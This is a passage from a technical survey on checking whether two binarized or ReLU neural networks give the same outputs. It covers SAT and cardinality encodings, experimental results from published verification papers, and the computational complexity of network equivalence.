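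Sinz also describes a much smaller encoding, the parallel counter, which adds up the literals as binary numbers and needs at most 198 new variables and 676 clauses for the same constraint. However, a solver may have to guess values before it detects that too many literals are true. With a sequential counter, forced deductions are enough, because the clauses make all the other literals false once 50 are true. Whether size or easy deduction matters more depends on the problem, so the shortest formula isn't necessarily the fastest to solve.

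The size of D also affects the number of variables. If a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least 90 of its 100 literals are true, counting the true literals takes 9,000 variables. The neuron outputs −1 exactly when at least 11 literals are false, so counting the false literals instead takes only 1,100.

Narodytska and colleagues encoded networks that take 784 pixels as input, turn each into one bit, and have hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. But they were for robustness checks, where each pixel could change by at most 5 grey levels, so most of the bits were probably constant. An equivalence check over all inputs leaves all 784 bits free. If D is near half the number of inputs, the counters for the first layer alone would need 200 × 784 × 392 variables, or about 61 million.

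Solvers can avoid this growth by handling the cardinality constraints directly. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, keep each neuron as a single constraint, which takes up one line of the input file and lists the literals, the threshold and the output variable. Their solver, like the earlier MiniSatCS by Jia and Rinard, then draws conclusions by counting. For a neuron that needs 50 of 100 literals, it uses four rules:

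- If 50 literals are true, the output is true.
- If 51 literals are false, the output is false.
- If the output is true and 50 literals are false, all the others are true.
- If the output is false and 49 literals are true, all the others are false.

Some solvers accept cardinality constraints but can't make them depend on another variable. For these solvers, Kovásznai and colleagues express "if v is true, at least D literals are true" by adding D copies of "not v" to the list of literals and requiring at least D true entries in total. If v is false, the copies alone satisfy the constraint. If v is true, the copies are all false, so at least D of the original literals must be true. A second constraint of the same kind covers the case where v is false.

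### Encoding argmax

The scores in the output block can be real numbers, since the biases are, but argmax only depends on which of two scores is larger. Narodytska and colleagues introduce a Boolean variable dᵢⱼ for each pair of classes, which is true exactly when class i scores at least as high as class j. Class i wins if dᵢⱼ is true for every j. Arranged in a table, the winner is the class whose row contains only true entries. (The printed formula in the 2018 paper adds up a column instead, which would select the lowest score, though the paper's example uses the row. Both Kovásznai and colleagues and Eraşcu and Postovan use the row.)

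Each comparison is another cardinality constraint. When class i's score is subtracted from class j's, every input for which the two classes have the same weight cancels out. Suppose that m inputs remain. Each contributes the literal xₚ if class i has weight +1 and class j has −1, or "not xₚ" if it is the other way round. A true literal puts class i ahead by 2 and a false one puts it behind by 2. If T of the m literals are true, the weighted sums differ by 2T − 2(m − T) = 4T − 2m, so class i scores at least as high when

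T ≥ ⌈(bⱼ − bᵢ)/4 + m/2⌉.

This equals the constant that Kovásznai and colleagues give. They complete the first paper's calculation to obtain the threshold.

Narodytska and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two classes whose weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and whose biases are −0.5 and 0.2. Both inputs remain, so m = 2, and the threshold for class 1 is ⌈0.7/4 + 1⌉ = 2. Class 1 therefore wins only when x₁ is true and x₂ is false, with scores of 1.5 and −1.8. Class 2 has the literals "not x₁" and x₂ and a threshold of ⌈−0.7/4 + 1⌉ = 1, so it wins for the other three inputs.

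Ten classes require 90 comparisons, or 45 if no two scores can be equal, because then dⱼᵢ is just the negation of dᵢⱼ.

Narodytska and colleagues assume that there are no ties. If two classes tie for the highest score, their formula can produce a false proof of equivalence. Two rows then contain only true entries, so the formula requires the label to be two different numbers at once. No assignment satisfies that, so the search excludes the input and misses any disagreement on it. Kovásznai and colleagues give each class its own output variable, so a tie makes two of them true. This can't exclude an input, but it can cause the check to report a disagreement between a network with a tie and one without, even if both would return the same label in use. The rule that the first class wins a tie is easy to add. Class i must score strictly higher than every class listed before it, which means rounding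 the threshold down and adding 1 for those comparisons.

### Connecting two networks

The formula for a whole network joins the formulas for its blocks with "and", using the output variables of one block as the inputs of the next. For two networks with labels o₁ and o₂, Narodytska and colleagues write the disagreement query as

BNN₁(x, o₁) and BNN₂(x, o₂) and o₁ ≠ o₂.

The networks share only the variables for x. Each has its own variables for hidden neurons and counters.

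The first two versions of the example neuron, with b = −0.5 and b = −1.0, lead to the same formula, so the solver can't find an input that makes their outputs differ. For b = −0.5 and b = −2.5, it needs an input that makes one of the formulas "x₁ or not x₂" and "x₁ and not x₂" true and the other false. It finds (+1, +1), where x₁ and x₂ are both true and only the first formula holds.

Images need one more step, because their pixels are numbers from 0 to 255. One option is to write each pixel as 8 bits. In their experiments, Narodytska and colleagues and Kovásznai and colleagues instead put a batch normalization and a sign function before the first block. This turns each pixel into a single bit that depends on whether the pixel is above or below a threshold. As with the neurons, this threshold can be rounded to an integer.

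For equivalence checks, Kovásznai and colleagues assume that both networks binarize their inputs in the same way, and leave this step out of the formula. The solver then searches over all combinations of bits, so a proof of equivalence holds for all images. But if the threshold for some pixel lies outside 0 to 255, that pixel's bit never changes, and a counterexample might use the bit value that no image can produce. If the networks binarize differently, say with thresholds of 100 and 120 for the same pixel, the formula has to include the pixel itself. Otherwise the solver could assign bits that require the pixel to be both below 100 and at least 120.

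Kim and Luedtke show that the first layer can also take grey levels directly as input. If the inputs are multiples of 1/255, so are the weighted sums, and the threshold can be rounded to the next multiple. The first-layer constraint then involves a sum of grey levels, so it no longer reduces to counting literals, but an integer-programming solver can handle it directly.

### An independent route through circuits

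In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a Boolean encoding at about the same time, using tools from chip design. Their BNNs have no batch normalization, and each neuron's bias is +1 or −1, so the bias can be treated as one more input. They represent +1 as 1 and −1 as 0, and build each neuron as a circuit. The circuit compares each input with its weight using an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. It then counts the 1s and checks whether they make up at least half of the gate outputs.

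In their example, a neuron has the inputs +1, −1, +1 and +1, the weights +1, −1, −1 and +1, and a bias of −1. Three of the four inputs match their weights and the bias counts as a mismatch, so three of the five bits are 1 and the neuron outputs +1. The weighted sum, including the bias, is 1, which gives the same output. Because the weights are constants, each XNOR gate either passes its input on or negates it, which gives the same literals as the method of Narodytska and colleagues.

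Cheng and colleagues connect the neurons into a network and add a circuit that outputs 1 if the network does something undesirable. The result is a miter, like those used to compare two versions of a chip. Standard tools convert it into clauses. They studied properties of a single network, such as whether it can give high scores to two traffic signs at once. For equivalence, the miter would contain two networks and a circuit that compares their labels.

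Cheng and colleagues' main addition is factoring, which shares work between neurons in the same layer. If two neurons have the same weights on some of their inputs, the count over those inputs is the same for both, so the circuit can compute it once. When n neurons have identical weights on k inputs, factoring leaves k(n − 1) fewer inputs to count. In their example, three neurons have six inputs each. Neurons 1 and 2 have the same weights on two inputs, and neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights on the other four, so factoring removes 2 + 4 of the 18 inputs to be counted, leaving 12.

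Finding the best factoring is NP-hard, even for a single group, so they use a fast method that picks good groups one after another. It roughly halved solving times in most of their tests. They regard their work as complementary to that of Narodytska and colleagues, who improved the encoding within each neuron and suggested sharing variables between counters as future work.

Equivalence checks seem particularly suitable for such sharing, because a compressed network often keeps most of the original's weights. Suppose compression flips one of the 784 weights of a first-layer neuron. A sequential counter can take the literals in any order, so the changed one can come last. The two versions of the neuron can then share the first 783 rows of the counter and differ only in the last. Sharing is harder in later layers, because each network has its own variables for the hidden neurons. The solver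 has to prove that two corresponding neurons always agree before it can merge them, as current tools do with circuits.

No encoding can make the problem easy in general. Cheng and colleagues proved that checking a property of a BNN is NP-complete, by showing that neurons can represent clauses. For the clause "x₃ or not x₅ or x₆", a neuron computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − 2. This is 1 if all three literals are false and negative otherwise, so the neuron outputs −1 exactly when the clause is true. The construction extends to equivalence checking if a second layer tests whether all the clause neurons output −1, so that the network outputs "yes" only for assignments that satisfy the formula. This network is equivalent to one that always outputs "no" if and only if the formula has no solution, so a fast method for checking the equivalence of any two BNNs would also solve SAT quickly.

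## Checking equivalence of binarized networks in practice

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how solvers perform on two trained BNNs. But most published experiments on BNNs test robustness, not equivalence.

### The query written out

The two-input neuron with weights 1 and −1 gives a query small enough to solve by hand. With a bias of −0.5, its output v₁ is "x₁ or not x₂". With a bias of −2.5, its output v₂ is "x₁ and not x₂". Writing ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the disagreement query for these two versions has eight clauses:

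(¬v₁ ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (v₁ ∨ ¬x₁), (v₁ ∨ x₂)  
(¬v₂ ∨ x₁), (¬v₂ ∨ ¬x₂), (v₂ ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₂)  
(v₁ ∨ v₂), (¬v₁ ∨ ¬v₂)

The first line defines v₁, the second defines v₂, and the third requires them to differ.

Suppose the solver first sets v₂ to true. The second line then forces x₁ to be true and x₂ to be false. These values make v₁ true as well, which violates the last clause. So v₂ must be false and v₁ true. The remaining clauses only require x₁ and x₂ to be equal, so setting both to true gives the counterexample (+1, +1). If the user adds the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) to exclude this input and runs the solver again, it finds (−1, −1). Excluding both inputs makes the formula unsatisfiable, so there are no other counterexamples.

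For biases of −0.5 and −1.0, the second line becomes a copy of the first with v₂ in place of v₁. If v₁ is true, v₂ must be false, which makes x₁ false and x₂ true, but then v₁ can't be true. If v₁ is false, the same argument with v₁ and v₂ exchanged leads to a contradiction. This proves that the two neurons are equivalent. The pair with biases of −1.0 and −2.5 has the same two counterexamples as the first pair.

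For whole networks, Narodytska and colleagues add a condition that keeps every pixel between a lower and an upper bound. This excludes impossible pixel values, which their definition of equivalence allows as written. Kovásznai and colleagues give each class its own output variable, so two networks' labels differ if their output variables differ for at least one class. Encoding this check for ten classes takes ten extra variables and 41 clauses, which is negligible compared with the number of clauses for the neurons.

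Kovásznai and colleagues require both networks to binarize images in the same way because the input bits are the only variables the networks share. An altered copy of a network usually binarizes images as the original does, but separately trained networks may not, since training sets the thresholds. If their thresholds for a pixel are 100 and 120, one could give the pixel two variables, p for "at least 100" and q for "at least 120", and add the clause (¬q ∨ p), because a pixel that reaches 120 also reaches 100. This takes much less computation than encoding the whole grey value.

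### The experiments of 2018

Narodytska and colleagues defined equivalence and described how to encode it, but they reported experiments only on robustness. Those experiments still give an idea of what the solvers can handle.

They trained the network described in the previous section on MNIST and on two harder versions of it, one with rotated digits and one with digits on photographic backgrounds. For each dataset they picked 200 correctly classified test images, 20 per digit, and checked whether changing each pixel by at most ε grey levels could change the label. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. The largest formula had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses, more than twice the average. The table gives the number of MNIST images solved and the average time per solved image.

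| ε | SAT | Integer programming | Counterexample-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 (77.3 s) | 130 (31.5 s) | 171 (34.1 s) |
| 3 | 187 (77.6 s) | 148 (29.0 s) | 181 (35.1 s) |
| 5 | 191 (79.5 s) | 165 (29.1 s) | 188 (36.3 s) |

The average times leave out unsolved images, which is the only reason integer programming looks fast. At ε = 1, it failed on 70 of the 200 images, while SAT failed on 20.

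"Solved" covers two outcomes: the solver either found an altered image with a wrong label or proved that none exists. Narodytska and colleagues give the split only for the digits on photographic backgrounds. With the SAT method, it was:

| ε | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 | 3 | 101 | 96 |

As the neighbourhood grows, fewer images are robust, so fewer proofs are possible. But the number of unsolved images also rose from 9 to 93, and Narodytska and colleagues note that the solver could no longer finish some proofs within the time limit. This is discouraging for equivalence checks over all images, where the neighbourhood is as large as it can be.

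### Splitting the formula

The counterexample-guided search in the last column of the first table uses the network's layered structure. Narodytska and colleagues split the robustness formula into a generator, which contains the limits on the altered image and the first block of the network, and a verifier, which contains the remaining blocks and the condition that the label is wrong. The two parts share only the outputs of the first block, 200 bits in this network.

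A solver finds an image that satisfies the generator and computes the image's 200 bits. It then checks whether the verifier can be true with these bits. If so, the image is a counterexample. If not, the solver reports a subset of the bits that was enough to cause the contradiction, and the search adds a clause to the generator that forbids this combination and repeats the process. If the generator becomes unsatisfiable, the network is robust on the original image.

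Suppose there are only three shared bits, and the label is wrong exactly when at least two of them are true. The generator proposes (true, false, false). The verifier fails, and bits 2 and 3 alone explain why, because when both are false, at most one bit can be true. The new clause, "bit 2 or bit 3", therefore also excludes (false, false, false) without testing it. With 200 bits, an explanation that uses 20 of them excludes 2¹⁸⁰ combinations at once.

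The explanation is a Craig interpolant. If two formulas A and B can't both be true, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. Here A states the proposed values of the shared bits, B is the verifier, and the interpolant is "bit 2 and bit 3 are false".

The guided search solved 197 images of rotated digits at ε = 1, compared with 179 for the plain SAT method, but the plain method solved more on ordinary MNIST. Kovásznai and colleagues later solved 195 of 200 MNIST images at ε = 1 without such splitting, in 26.8 seconds on average, using solvers that accept cardinality constraints directly. They trained their own network, so the comparison is only approximate.

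Narodytska and colleagues say that the search works similarly for other properties. In an equivalence check, the generator would contain the first blocks of both networks, so there would be 400 shared bits. If the networks differ only in their output blocks, splitting the formula just before those blocks would be better. The generator would then contain the common blocks once, and the verifier would only have to compare the two output blocks.

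### From one image to all images

An equivalence query compares two networks on every image, whereas a robustness query checks one network in the neighbourhood of a single image whose correct label is known. With ten classes, the two networks can disagree in 90 ways, one for each ordered pair of different labels. One proof of equivalence covers all images, but robustness needs a separate proof for each.

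The input limits in a robustness query also help modern solvers, which learn from contradictions. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* that the formula for a BNN only simulates the network on all possible inputs, so contradictions come mainly from extra constraints on the inputs and outputs. In an equivalence query over all images, the only substantial constraint is at the output, where the labels must differ, so a solver may have to assign many variables before it meets a contradiction.

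Kim and Luedtke searched for the largest total change to an image for which they could prove a network robust, with at most an hour per attempt. Changing one pixel from black to white counted as 1. For the largest of their nine networks, with 1,100 hidden neurons, the average over ten images was 0.64 with a standard formulation and 3.88 with their best method. The better result is equivalent to changing about four pixels from black to white, while covering every possible image would require a total of several hundred. For the smallest network, all five methods they compared reached the same average, 7.23, so the limit there was probably due to real misclassifications rather than the solvers' speed.

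Their best method first finds neurons whose output can't change within the neighbourhood and fixes their values. This doesn't work in the first layer when the check covers all bit patterns, because every non-constant neuron there can output both values.

However, a larger domain makes counterexamples easier to find. If two networks differ substantially, running both on random images may be enough to answer an equivalence query over all images. The query is difficult when the networks are equivalent or differ on very few inputs.

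### Forty altered copies

Kovásznai and colleagues ran equivalence checks on trained BNNs. They used the same architecture as in 2018, trained on MNIST to 93% accuracy. They made 20 altered copies by flipping 2 randomly chosen weights in each, and a second series by flipping 5 weights in each. They compared each copy with the original, with a time limit of 300 seconds.

Their program runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. MiniCARD is a SAT solver that accepts cardinality constraints, Z3 is an SMT solver, and Gurobi is an optimisation solver.

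| Solvers | 2 flipped weights | 5 flipped weights |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCARD and Z3 | 19 solved (92.3 s) | 20 solved (64.5 s) |
| MiniCARD, Z3 and Gurobi | 17 solved (124.5 s) | 19 solved (77.1 s) |

Adding Gurobi made the results worse, probably because three programs then competed for the two cores of the processor.

These times are surprisingly short for a query about all 2⁷⁸⁴ bit patterns, but all the flipped weights are in the output block's matrix, which has 1,000 weights. The four hidden layers are the same in both networks, so the experiment doesn't cover the changes to hidden layers that ordinary compression would make.

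Kovásznai and colleagues also don't report how many of the solved cases were proofs and how many counterexamples. In their conclusions, they praise the results "on the SAT instances". Elsewhere in the paper, a SAT answer means the solver found a counterexample, so the phrase suggests that the good results were for networks that weren't equivalent.

The arithmetic of the output block also suggests that most of the altered copies are probably not equivalent to the original. Flipping one weight changes the score of one class by exactly 2, so two flips can change one class's lead over another by at most 4, and five flips by at most 10. The label can therefore change only on inputs where the original network's best scores are this close. There are probably many such inputs among the 2⁷⁸⁴ bit patterns.

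The running times also fit this explanation. More flips create more disagreements, which should make a counterexample easier to find, and the average time fell from 92.3 to 64.5 seconds. The average also fell in the robustness tests, from 26.8 seconds at ε = 1 to 8.7 seconds at ε = 5. The one unsolved copy may be equivalent to the original, or it may have a counterexample that is hard to find.

The experiment shows that solvers can find rare disagreements between two nearly identical BNNs, but it may not include any proofs of equivalence. To measure how long proofs take, one could compare a BNN with a copy that is equivalent by construction, made for example by flipping the signs of a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights or by changing its bias too little to affect its threshold. Eleftheriadis and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind on full-precision networks by comparing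 each network with an exact copy.

Encoding the identical hidden layers only once would also help. Kovásznai and colleagues encode both networks in full, with separate variables for the 500 hidden neurons in each. If the networks shared these variables, the query would contain one network with two output blocks.

### Later solvers

Solvers for BNNs have become much faster since 2018, but their developers have mostly tested them on robustness.

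Part of the progress comes from training networks that are easier to verify. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues allow weights of 0, which remove an input from a neuron's count. On MNIST, this reduced the number of non-zero weights from 623,000 to 32,000, while accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. Most runs on the original dense network ran out of memory or time, but on the sparse networks the solver finished at least 95% of the tests within 100 seconds in all but one setting. The tests searched for misclassified images or estimated how common they are, and did not check equivalence.

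Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, found that the position of the zeros also affects solving time. They compared two small convolutional networks in which 81% and 84% of the weights were 0. The solver averaged 756 seconds per image on the first network, where only 16% of the first layer's weights were 0, and 0.002 seconds on the second, where 91% were. They also penalised high neuron thresholds during training. For a larger MNIST network, this reduced the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same penalty reduced accuracy much more, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

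Jia and Rinard mention network equivalence as a property that SAT can express, but they tested only robustness. Sparse weights and low thresholds should make equivalence queries easier too, since they simplify the formula for any input. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues also train neurons to keep the same output throughout a neighbourhood, which probably wouldn't help with equivalence. However, someone who wants to check a compressed network against an existing original can't retrain the original to make solving easier, because the result would be a third network.

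Yang and colleagues worked on making solvers' answers trustworthy. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it, but when a solver reports that there is none, the result might be due to a bug. Their solver therefore records its reasoning as a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. Of 960 robustness problems, 125 had no counterexample. The solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit, compared with 77 for the best general-purpose SAT solver they tried. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug that made their solver draw wrong conclusions about some neurons. Ordinary testing could easily have missed it. They didn't test equivalence, but proofs of equivalence would benefit from the same checking.

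Counting methods can measure how often two networks disagree. In the one-neuron example with biases of −0.5 and −2.5, the query has two solutions among four inputs, so the neurons disagree on half of them. For larger formulas, Yang and colleagues use an approximate method. It repeatedly adds a random condition that about half of the remaining solutions satisfy, until few enough are left to list. If 50 solutions remain after 30 conditions, the estimate is 50 × 2³⁰, or about 54 billion. With their settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. They obtained fully checked counts for 827 of the 960 robustness problems. The method could also be used on a disagreement query, but a count over all bit patterns would mostly cover images that look like static, so a practical count would have to restrict the inputs.

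Another approach translates a whole network into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one input bit at a time. Two equivalent networks have identical diagrams if both diagrams test the bits in the same order and contain no redundant parts. Checking equivalence is then trivial, but building the diagrams can take an enormous amount of memory. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues report that such translations have produced compact diagrams for some BNNs. They list exact counting and explanations of individual decisions as applications, but don't mention equivalence.

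The more recent work also concentrates on robustness, the only property Kim and Luedtke tested. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses Ising machines, special hardware that searches for good solutions to problems with binary variables. These machines usually search heuristically, so failing to find a difference between two networks wouldn't prove that they are equivalent. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study the theoretical difficulty of three verification problems but don't present a new solver for equivalence.

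### Separately trained networks

An arXiv search for equivalence experiments on BNNs turned up no proof that two independently trained BNNs give the same label on every input. A single search could have missed one, but such proofs are probably rare because separately trained networks usually disagree on some ordinary images.

In one experiment, Jia and Rinard combined a small and a large convolutional BNN, both trained on MNIST, and rejected every image on which the two disagreed. To fool this pair, an attacker needs an image to which both networks give the same wrong label. The formula given to the solver therefore contains two different networks with the same input, as in an equivalence query, but its solutions are shared mistakes instead of disagreements. The solver took only 0.003 seconds per image on average.

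Their results also contain information about equivalence, which they don't discuss. The small network classified 94.31% of the test images correctly, the large one 96.36%, and the pair 93.32%. The pair is correct only when both networks are, so only the small network was right on 0.99% of the images and only the large one on 3.04%. The two networks therefore disagree on at least 4.03% of the test images, or about 400 of 10,000. These accuracies are enough to show, without a solver, that the networks are not label-equivalent on all images.

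In the neighbourhoods of most test images, however, the two networks are provably label-equivalent. Jia and Rinard let every pixel change by up to 30% of its range. The small network was provably correct throughout the neighbourhood for 66.42% of the images, and the large one for 77.59%. If at least one network is correct throughout a neighbourhood, the two can't make the same mistake there, so an attack on the pair must fail. Attacks failed for 82.79% of the images, so at least one network was correct throughout for at most that share. Both were therefore correct throughout for at least 66.42 + 77.59 − 82.79 = 61.22% of the images, and they always give the same label in those neighbourhoods.

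## Why real-valued weights make the check harder

Most networks that people compress have real-valued weights, which make exact checking harder. Jia and Rinard ran exact robustness checks between 338 and 2,441 times faster on BNNs than on full-precision networks of the same architecture. They needed a special solver and special training to do so, and earlier BNN verifiers had scaled even worse than those for full-precision networks. Despite this speed gap, the full-precision problem does not belong to a harder complexity class.

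### The same worst case

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and to coNP if every "no" answer has one. An input on which two BNNs give different outputs is a certificate that they aren't equivalent, so BNN equivalence belongs to coNP.

BNN equivalence is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, because a BNN can represent a Boolean formula with one neuron per clause, as in the construction by Cheng and colleagues. Goyal and Dutta describe the neuron that combines the clauses. It adds the m clause outputs, subtracts m − 1 and takes the sign. With five clauses, it computes 5 − 4 = 1 if all are true, and at most 3 − 4 = −1 otherwise. Deciding whether a BNN can ever output +1 is therefore NP-complete. A BNN that never outputs +1 is equivalent to a network that always outputs −1, so BNN equivalence is coNP-complete.

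Teuber and colleagues proved that epsilon-closeness of ReLU networks is coNP-complete too. They start from an NP-complete question about a single network N: does any input satisfy a given list of linear conditions on N's input and output? They then compare N with a second network, which computes N(x) plus an extra term. For the single condition N(x) ≤ 0 and ε = 0.1, the extra term is

d* = max(0, 0.2 − max(0, N(x) + 0.1)).

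The value of d* is 0.2 when N(x) is −0.3, 0.1 when N(x) is 0, and 0.05 when N(x) is 0.05. The two networks therefore differ by at least ε exactly where the condition holds. With several conditions, the inner maximum becomes the largest of the corresponding terms, which ReLU neurons can also compute. Proving that the two networks are ε-close is then the same as proving that no input satisfies all the conditions.

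The second network has to carry N's outputs, some of which may be negative, through additional ReLU layers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the equation z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which lets two ReLU neurons pass on any number. According to the notes, the single-network question reduces to linear programming if the activation functions are the identity function. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from the nonlinearity of the activation functions.

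### A short counterexample among infinitely many inputs

Closeness is less obviously in coNP, because a counterexample is now a list of real numbers, which could have infinitely many digits. Teuber and colleagues only remark that anyone given a counterexample can compute both outputs and compare them. An argument by Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, fills this gap. Its certificate is the activation pattern, a list of which ReLU neurons are active. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function, and finding a suitable input becomes a linear program.

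The miniature network from the first section shows how this works. After the second output bias rose to 3.9, the two versions disagreed wherever 3h₁ + h₂ < 1.9, with h₁ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1). The second neuron is always active on the domain, so only two patterns are possible:

| First neuron | Condition for the pattern | Condition for a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
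| Inactive | 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ < 0.9 |
| Active | 2x₁ − x₂ < 1 | x₁ − x₂ > 0.42 |

The first row describes a triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0.58, 0.16). The second describes a neighbouring triangle with corners (0.42, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.58, 0.16). Together, the two triangles contain every counterexample.

A linear-programming solver minimizes 3h₁ + h₂, and in both triangles the minimum is at (0.5, 0). In general, a linear program with a bounded region has an optimal solution at a corner. A corner is the solution of a few linear equations, so if the weights are fractions, its coordinates are fractions of limited length. So if any counterexample exists, a short one does too. But the right pattern isn't known in advance, and two networks with 500 ReLU neurons each could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, although many never occur.

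### When one hidden layer is enough

Stargalla and colleagues also show that deciding whether two ReLU networks are strictly equivalent takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed depth of two or more hidden layers.

If two networks each have one hidden layer, their difference is also a network with one hidden layer, and they are equivalent exactly when that difference is zero everywhere. Each neuron bends the function along the line (or plane) where the neuron's input is zero. Bends in different places can't cancel, so it is enough to group the neurons by where they bend the function and add up the slope changes in each group. For example, 3·max(0, 2x − 2) and 6·max(0, x − 1) both bend at x = 1, where each slope increases by 6, so the bends cancel in the difference. If all the bends cancel, the difference is a linear function plus a constant, which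 is easy to check for zero.

With a second hidden layer, a network can represent SAT formulas, but fractional inputs can make an unsatisfiable formula count as true. For example, no true-or-false assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". But if x₁ = x₂ = ½, every literal is worth ½, so each clause adds up to 1 and counts as true. Stargalla and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which is zero when an input is 0 or 1 and rises to ½ halfway between. Their network gives a positive output only near points that correspond to satisfying assignments, so it is equivalent to the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

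For networks with one hidden layer, it is harder to decide whether two classifiers always give the same label than whether their logits are always equal. Stargalla and colleagues cite a theorem by Froese and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network g with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. Suppose one classifier has the logits (0, g(x)), another always has the logits (0, 0), and ties go to the first class. The two are label-equivalent exactly when g is never positive.

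Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time equivalence check for bottleneck networks with two hidden layers and generic weights. They show that dropping either condition makes the problem coNP-hard.

### Sums with too many possible values

Although the worst cases are alike for both kinds of network, real weights can make even a tiny network hard to check. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) considers ReLU networks with a final step that turns the output into 0 or 1. It proves that deciding whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, even with only three hidden neurons and inputs restricted to 0 and 1. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum.

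A simplified version of the construction uses the numbers on the list as weights. The inputs decide which group each number joins, and s is the difference between the two sums. Three neurons then compute

max(0, s + 1) − 2·max(0, s) + max(0, s − 1),

which is 1 if s = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. The network outputs 1 for some input exactly when the list can be divided equally.

With 784 binary inputs and weights of +1 and −1, each neuron's weighted sum has only 785 possible values, so three neurons have at most 785³ combinations of sums, or about 484 million. A program can go through the inputs one at a time and keep a table of the combinations reached so far. If the weights have many digits, each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible input settings may give a different sum, and the table can become as large as the list of settings. Restricting the weights to 32-bit integers limits the table's size,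 but it could still have more than 10³⁷ entries.

### No threshold to round

The BNN encoding depended on replacing each neuron's real-valued parameters with one integer. In the two-input example neuron, changing the bias from −0.5 to −1.0 did not change the output, because both thresholds led to the same condition. The table shows what happens if ReLU replaces the sign function in this neuron.

| x₁ − x₂ | Sign, either bias | ReLU, b = −0.5 | ReLU, b = −1.0 |
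|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.196 | 0.166 |

The sign function discards the change of 0.03, while ReLU passes it on to the next layer whenever the neuron is active. Merging batch normalization into the weights and bias still reduces the number of parameters, but they remain real numbers. Because small changes are no longer lost, compression rarely leaves a full-precision network's outputs exactly as they were. It is usually more useful to ask how far the outputs have moved, and a solver has to track magnitudes in every layer to answer that.

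Binary activations also limit the effect of depth. Goyal and Dutta consider an image with a patch of a single colour c, where c can be any real number. As c changes, each first-layer neuron of a BNN switches at most once, and later neurons can only switch when a first-layer neuron does. Two BNNs with 200 first-layer neurons each can therefore change their labels at no more than 400 values of c. Testing these values and one colour from each of the 401 intervals around them shows whether the networks are label-equivalent for every colour of a patch in a given position.

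In a ReLU network, every layer can add new bends. As x goes from 0 to 1, max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each time the result goes through the same function again, the number of straight pieces doubles. Twenty such layers, with two neurons each, produce about a million pieces.

### Two kinks almost in the same place

A solver must consider two cases for each ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative. When the second network is a slightly altered copy of the first, many of its cases are nearly the same as those of the first.

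Suppose compression changes the first weight of the miniature's neuron max(0, −2x₁ + x₂ + 1) from −2 to −1.999. Over most of the domain, both versions are active or both are inactive, but in a narrow strip only the altered neuron is active. For x₂ = 0, the strip runs from x₁ = 0.5 to about 0.50025. It is never wider than 0.0005, and inside it the two neurons' outputs differ by at most 0.001. A solver that splits on every neuron still has to treat the strip as a separate case. With 20 such pairs, there could be 3²⁰ combinations (about 3.5 billion), compared with 2²⁰ (about a million) for one network alone.

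Thin strips also cause numerical problems. Linear-programming solvers usually work with rounded numbers and accept constraint violations, typically of about a millionth, so they may fail to distinguish a very thin region from an empty one. Teuber and colleagues observed a solver that returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before, or suddenly reported that the problem was infeasible. They now use 64-bit numbers and discard a case only after a solver that uses exact fractions has confirmed that it is empty. For networks that differ only by truncated weights, they still recommend methods that directly bound the difference between the two networks.

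Two versions of a BNN neuron don't produce such strips because their integer thresholds are either equal or differ by at least 1. The solver therefore never has to decide whether an extremely small region contains a point.

### Smooth activation functions

The argument for short counterexamples requires activation functions made of straight pieces. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has none, so no choice of cases turns the query into a linear program. A check on labels can skip a softmax at the end of a classifier, but it has to include the softmax in the hidden layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

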